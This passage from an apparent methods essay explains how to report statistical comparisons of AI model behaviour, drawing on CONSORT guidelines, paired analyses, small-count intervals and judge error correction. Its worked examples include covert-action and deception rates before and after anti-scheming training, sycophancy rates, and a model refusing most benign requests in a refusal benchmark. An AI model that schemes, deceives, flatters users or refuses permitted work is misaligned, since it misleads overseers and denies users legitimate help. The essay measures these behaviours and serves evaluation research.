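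The covert-action results support both views. If o3's training were applied where the baseline rate was 1%, subtracting 12.6 points would give an impossible negative rate, while dividing by 32.5 would give 0.03%. But the 0.03% prediction is correct only if the ratio is the same in both settings, and in OpenAI's chat test the deception rate fell by a factor of only 2.2.

CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, asks for both. For outcomes with two values, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for an absolute effect (the difference) and a relative one (a ratio or odds ratio), each with a confidence interval. One reason it gives is that doctors and the public both tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. Its model example comes from a trial of early against delayed treatment in newborns:

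| Outcome | Early treatment | Delayed treatment | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or continued need for oxygen | 429 of 1,344 babies (31.9%) | 514 of 1,346 babies (38.2%) | −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) |

A comparison of two AI models fits the same table with no changes except the labels.

CONSORT also suggests the number needed to treat, which is one divided by the difference. For o3, a fall of 12.6 points means the training prevented one covert action in about every 8 runs. This is easy to picture, but it brings back the problem of small denominators. If a difference is 2 points with an interval from −1 to 5, the number needed to treat is 50, and its interval has ends at −100 and 20. The range between them passes through infinity because the interval for the difference includes zero.

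### When readers want one number

One objection is that readers want a single number. A headline has room for only one, and a leaderboard or safety threshold needs one to sort or decide by.

A sentence can include more than one measure. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* gives an example in which treatment succeeded for 682 (88%) of 778 patients in one group and 563 (76%) of 744 in the other, with an adjusted ratio of 1.18 and an interval from 1.03 to 1.34. Treatment therefore failed for about 12% of the first group and 24% of the second, so the first group's failure rate was about half the second's. Readers couldn't work that out from the ratio of 1.18 alone. Similarly, "from 13% to 0.4%" takes no more space in a headline than "a thirtyfold reduction".

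Leaderboards and thresholds need one deciding statistic. Researchers can choose it before they see the results, check that scores can reach the threshold, and report the rates beside the statistic.

A harder objection is that most trials in medicine, where the rule comes from, don't follow it. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that earlier reviews found only 8% to 20% of trials did. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that 8% of trials gave both absolute and relative effects with confidence intervals, and argues that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it. It suggests that reporting the rate in each group plus either kind of effect could fully describe the result.

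That is a sensible minimum for AI research too, provided researchers give counts as well as rates. A reader can quickly calculate every other statistic from the counts. But counts aren't always enough to calculate the right interval, which also depends on whether the models answered the same prompts and how often each prompt was repeated.

### An interval for the comparison

Many evaluations show an error bar for each model and leave readers to check whether the bars overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, advises declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also treats non-overlapping intervals as evidence of a difference. But the CONSORT guideline calls it a common error to report an interval for each group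 instead of one for the effect.

The earlier example of models A and B shows why. Model A's rate of 4% has an interval from 2.8% to 5.2%, and model B's rate of 2% has an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference, 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, excludes zero.

The overlap rule is stricter because it adds the two standard errors directly instead of combining their squares. When the two are equal, the difference between models must be 1.4 times as large to meet the rule. The rule would then wrongly find a difference between two identical models in about 0.6% of comparisons instead of 5%. This strictness may suit a leaderboard, but in a safety test it makes researchers more likely to miss a real deterioration.

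Overlap doesn't show that two models are equivalent either. Two very small tests will usually produce overlapping intervals because both intervals are wide.

### Models that answer the same prompts

Some prompts elicit flattery from almost any model. If models A and B answer the same prompts, part of the luck in choosing those prompts affects both models' flattery rates equally and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

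Suppose both models flatter the user on 15 of the 1,000 prompts, only A does on 25, and only B does on 5. The rates are still 4% and 2%. If a is the number of prompts where both show the behavior, b the number where only A does, c the number where only B does, and n the total, the standard errors are

SE(difference) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

SE(log ratio) = √((b + c)/[(a + b)(a + c)]).

| Statistic | Treating the trials as separate | Pairing by prompt |
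|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points (0.5 to 3.5) | 2 points (0.9 to 3.1) |
| Ratio | 2 (1.2 to 3.4) | 2 (1.4 to 2.9) |

Pairing improves the precision of both statistics about as much as doubling the number of prompts would, without requiring more data. The gain depends on how often the models agree. If they had never flattered on the same prompt, the paired interval for the difference would be very slightly wider than the ordinary one.

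For scores of any kind, Miller gives a version that uses the correlation r between the two models' scores:

SE(difference) = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>).

In the example, the correlation r is 0.52. Readers can't calculate it from two published rates, so Miller recommends a table with the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation. In his invented example, one model leads on a mathematics test and the other leads on two further tests, but the paired intervals show that only the first model's lead is statistically significant.

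Repeating each prompt also reduces noise, but with diminishing returns. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

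Tests differ in how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions and how much comes from repeated attempts at the same question. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first, the models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, more of the variation came from repeated attempts. Adding questions would do the most to make the estimate for the first task more precise, while repeating questions would be more useful for the second.

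Lowering the temperature to make a model's answers more consistent is a poor substitute for repeats, because it can change the rate itself. In another of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering each true-or-false question correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 100%. Its average score is 67% at the normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 75%.

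Researchers who repeat prompts can use a statistical model that groups the results by prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own starting level and reports odds ratios with 95% intervals. These odds ratios describe the effect within a prompt. They are usually further from 1 than the odds ratio calculated from the total counts, because that ratio isn't an average of the within-prompt ratios. Reporting the rates too keeps readers from confusing the two kinds of odds ratio.

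### Small counts and small denominators

The usual confidence interval around a rate is unreliable when there are few events. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Large benchmarks can have the same problem when researchers split them into small categories.

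By their formula, the interval extends below zero whenever there are three events or fewer in a test of any realistic size. Four events in 1,000 trials, the invented count for o3 after training, give an ordinary interval of 0.01% to 0.79%, which barely stays above zero. The Wilson method, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian intervals, gives 0.16% to 1.0%. The ordinary interval wrongly includes rates close to zero and excludes 0.9%.

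A minimum number of events is a better safeguard for a ratio than a minimum number of trials. The table assumes that the other condition has many events, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the condition with fewer.

| Events in the rarer condition | 95% interval: multiply and divide the ratio by | Trials needed if the rate is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 6,250 |
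| 100 | 1.2 | 25,000 |

With 25 events, the interval for a thirtyfold fall would run from about 20 to 44, so 25 seems a reasonable minimum for putting a ratio in a headline. With fewer events, researchers can lead with the two rates and give the lower end of the ratio's interval, as in "at least twelvefold".

For a normalized score, the gap between floor and ceiling should be large compared with its standard error. If the gap is ten times its standard error, sampling error in the gap will rarely change the score by more than about a fifth. For two models that each answer a different set of 1,000 questions with accuracies around 70%, this requires a gap of about 20 points. Chen and colleagues required baselines below 0.9, a simpler rule that guarantees some headroom but does not depend on the number of questions.

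*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) shows how to report sparse counts. The study examined 1,482 posts on X from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai tested whether posts containing complaints about a loss of choice were more likely to contain demands for users' rights. For each comparison, the study reports the share of posts in each group, the ratio, the difference in percentage points and the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables.

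Lai calculates intervals for the ratios with the logarithm method used above for covert actions, and adds half an event to each count when one of them is zero. The study also repeats the comparison with a stricter definition of lost choice. Readers can therefore see whether a large ratio comes from a tiny baseline and whether it remains large under the stricter definition.

The format doesn't remove every problem. The logarithm method treats posts as independent, but the 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. If each account had written the same number of posts and always made the same complaints, the intervals would need to be about twice as wide. Lai's word lists also missed many complaints about lost choice, so some of those posts are in the wrong group and the two groups look more alike than they are. Lai therefore calls the estimates "coarse lower bounds".

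### Decisions to make before the results

A researcher who calculates five statistics and publishes the most striking one will usually exaggerate, even if all five are correct. Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist*, ask trial researchers to specify each outcome in advance, including what they will measure and when, and how they will combine the measurements across a group, and to label any analysis they added later. A similar plan for an AI evaluation would name the behavior, the baseline model, the main statistic and the rule for combining tests.

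Järviniemi and colleagues, who preregistered their study of unsanctioned behavior, describe a related problem they call circular analysis. Researchers often adjust a test until a model misbehaves, then change one feature and see the misbehavior decline. Some of that decline would have happened without the change, because the researchers stopped adjusting the test when the rate happened to be high.

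The effect can be large. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a test, a model misbehaves in 5% of runs on every version, and the team runs each version 50 times. The version with the highest measured rate will, by luck, average about 11%. If the team then removes a feature that has no effect and runs that version again, the rate will probably be near 5%, and the feature will appear to have doubled misbehavior. Measuring the baseline again on new runs avoids this error. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

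Deciding when to stop testing raises the same issue. The CONSORT guideline cites a review of 143 medical trials that ended early because the treatment seemed to work. The trials with the fewest events reported the largest effects. *Don't Pass@k* suggests adding trials until the interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance. This is safer than stopping when the result looks good, because the rule depends on precision rather than directly on which model is ahead.

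Comparing many models also produces false differences. The 19 models in *RefusalBench* form 171 pairs. If all 19 behaved identically, ordinary 95% intervals would still show a difference in about eight or nine pairs. Dividing the allowed 5% error rate by 171 corrects for this and makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a free program, evalstats, that widens the intervals automatically and groups models that are statistically tied. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* corrects its main tests for the same reason and labels the rest as exploratory.

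### Stating the judge's error rate

Järviniemi and colleagues refined the instructions to their AI judges until misclassifications "were rare". A number would be more useful, since even rare false alarms can distort a comparison of rare behaviors. If a report gives the judge's sensitivity, s, and its false-positive rate, f, readers can reverse the formula used for the DeepSeek results:

true rate = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

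In the first section's example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate produced measured rates of 5.5% and 3.8%. The formula recovers the true rates of 4% and 2%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of f. Suppose the researchers estimated f from 200 replies that people had checked and found free of flattery, and the judge had wrongly flagged four of them. The 95% interval for f would run from 0.8% to 5.0%. At the upper end, model B's corrected rate would be negative, so this check is too small to show whether model B flatters users at all. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3,000 clean replies with no false positives to show that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

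Evalstats can correct a comparison by combining the judge's scores with a smaller set of human labels. Its developers caution that such corrections work poorly with very few labels, and in their simulations false positives were hardest to control at around 15 examples. Researchers with so few human labels should report the uncorrected counts and say that the judge's accuracy is largely unknown.

### What guidance for AI evaluations covers

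No published guideline sets reporting standards for comparisons of AI behavior as CONSORT does for trials. The closest is NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026. The draft offers voluntary guidance in three parts, the last of which is about analyzing and reporting results. It covers only automated benchmarks, whereas the eight cases include human debates, uplift trials and attack competitions.

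In its February 2026 report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score covers only the test's own questions or also the wider set of similar questions. The answer can change the result of a comparison. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly on the test but not on the wider set.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models they compare. It allows prompts to vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, and most of the comparisons discussed here are tests of that kind.

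HiBayES offers a method more than a reporting rule. Luettgau and colleagues developed it partly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points. It analyzes related tests together, so each estimate draws partly on the others. This makes estimates based on few runs more stable, but it can pull a truly unusual result toward the average.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticize safety thresholds that depend on a single estimate. They question whether, with a limit of 25%, a score of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% is risky, and they recommend basing decisions on probabilities. In Anthropic's uplift trial, for example, Opus 4's estimated ratio was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8. If the trial's ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a simple Bayesian calculation that treats all scores as equally likely at the start gives roughly a 30% probability that the true ratio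 was above the limit. That probability explains the company's caution better than the estimate alone does.

### Current practice and a rewritten comparison

Published results follow these conventions unevenly. Salvi and colleagues gave an interval for their main comparison, but the thirtyfold, twelvefold and "49% more" headline figures had none. CAISI's 2026 reports give more rates than its DeepSeek announcement did, but they mix two kinds of error bar.

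Anthropic's system cards have adopted some of the conventions. The Opus 4 card did not explain its ± figures, but the Opus 4.5 card reported thresholds set in advance. The Opus 5 card reported the small number of attempts behind its comparison of protein designs, so readers can see that the comparison is weak evidence.

*RefusalBench* publishes enough detail for a reader to rewrite one of its comparisons in the recommended form. Its refusal rates for benign prompts, 91.5% for Kimi K2.6 and 3.0% for Grok 4.20, could become:

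> Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 each received the same 47 benign requests five times. Kimi refused 215 of 235 times (91.5%) and Grok refused 7 times (3.0%), a difference of 88 percentage points (95% interval, 79 to 98). Kimi refused about 31 times as often, but this ratio is very uncertain (6 to 157) because Grok refused so rarely.

The intervals assume the worst case, in which five answers to the same prompt are no more informative than one. If all the answers were independent, the intervals would narrow to 84–93 points for the difference and 15–64 for the ratio. A paired analysis of the published replies would replace both assumptions with a measured value. The comparison also needs the judges' error rates.
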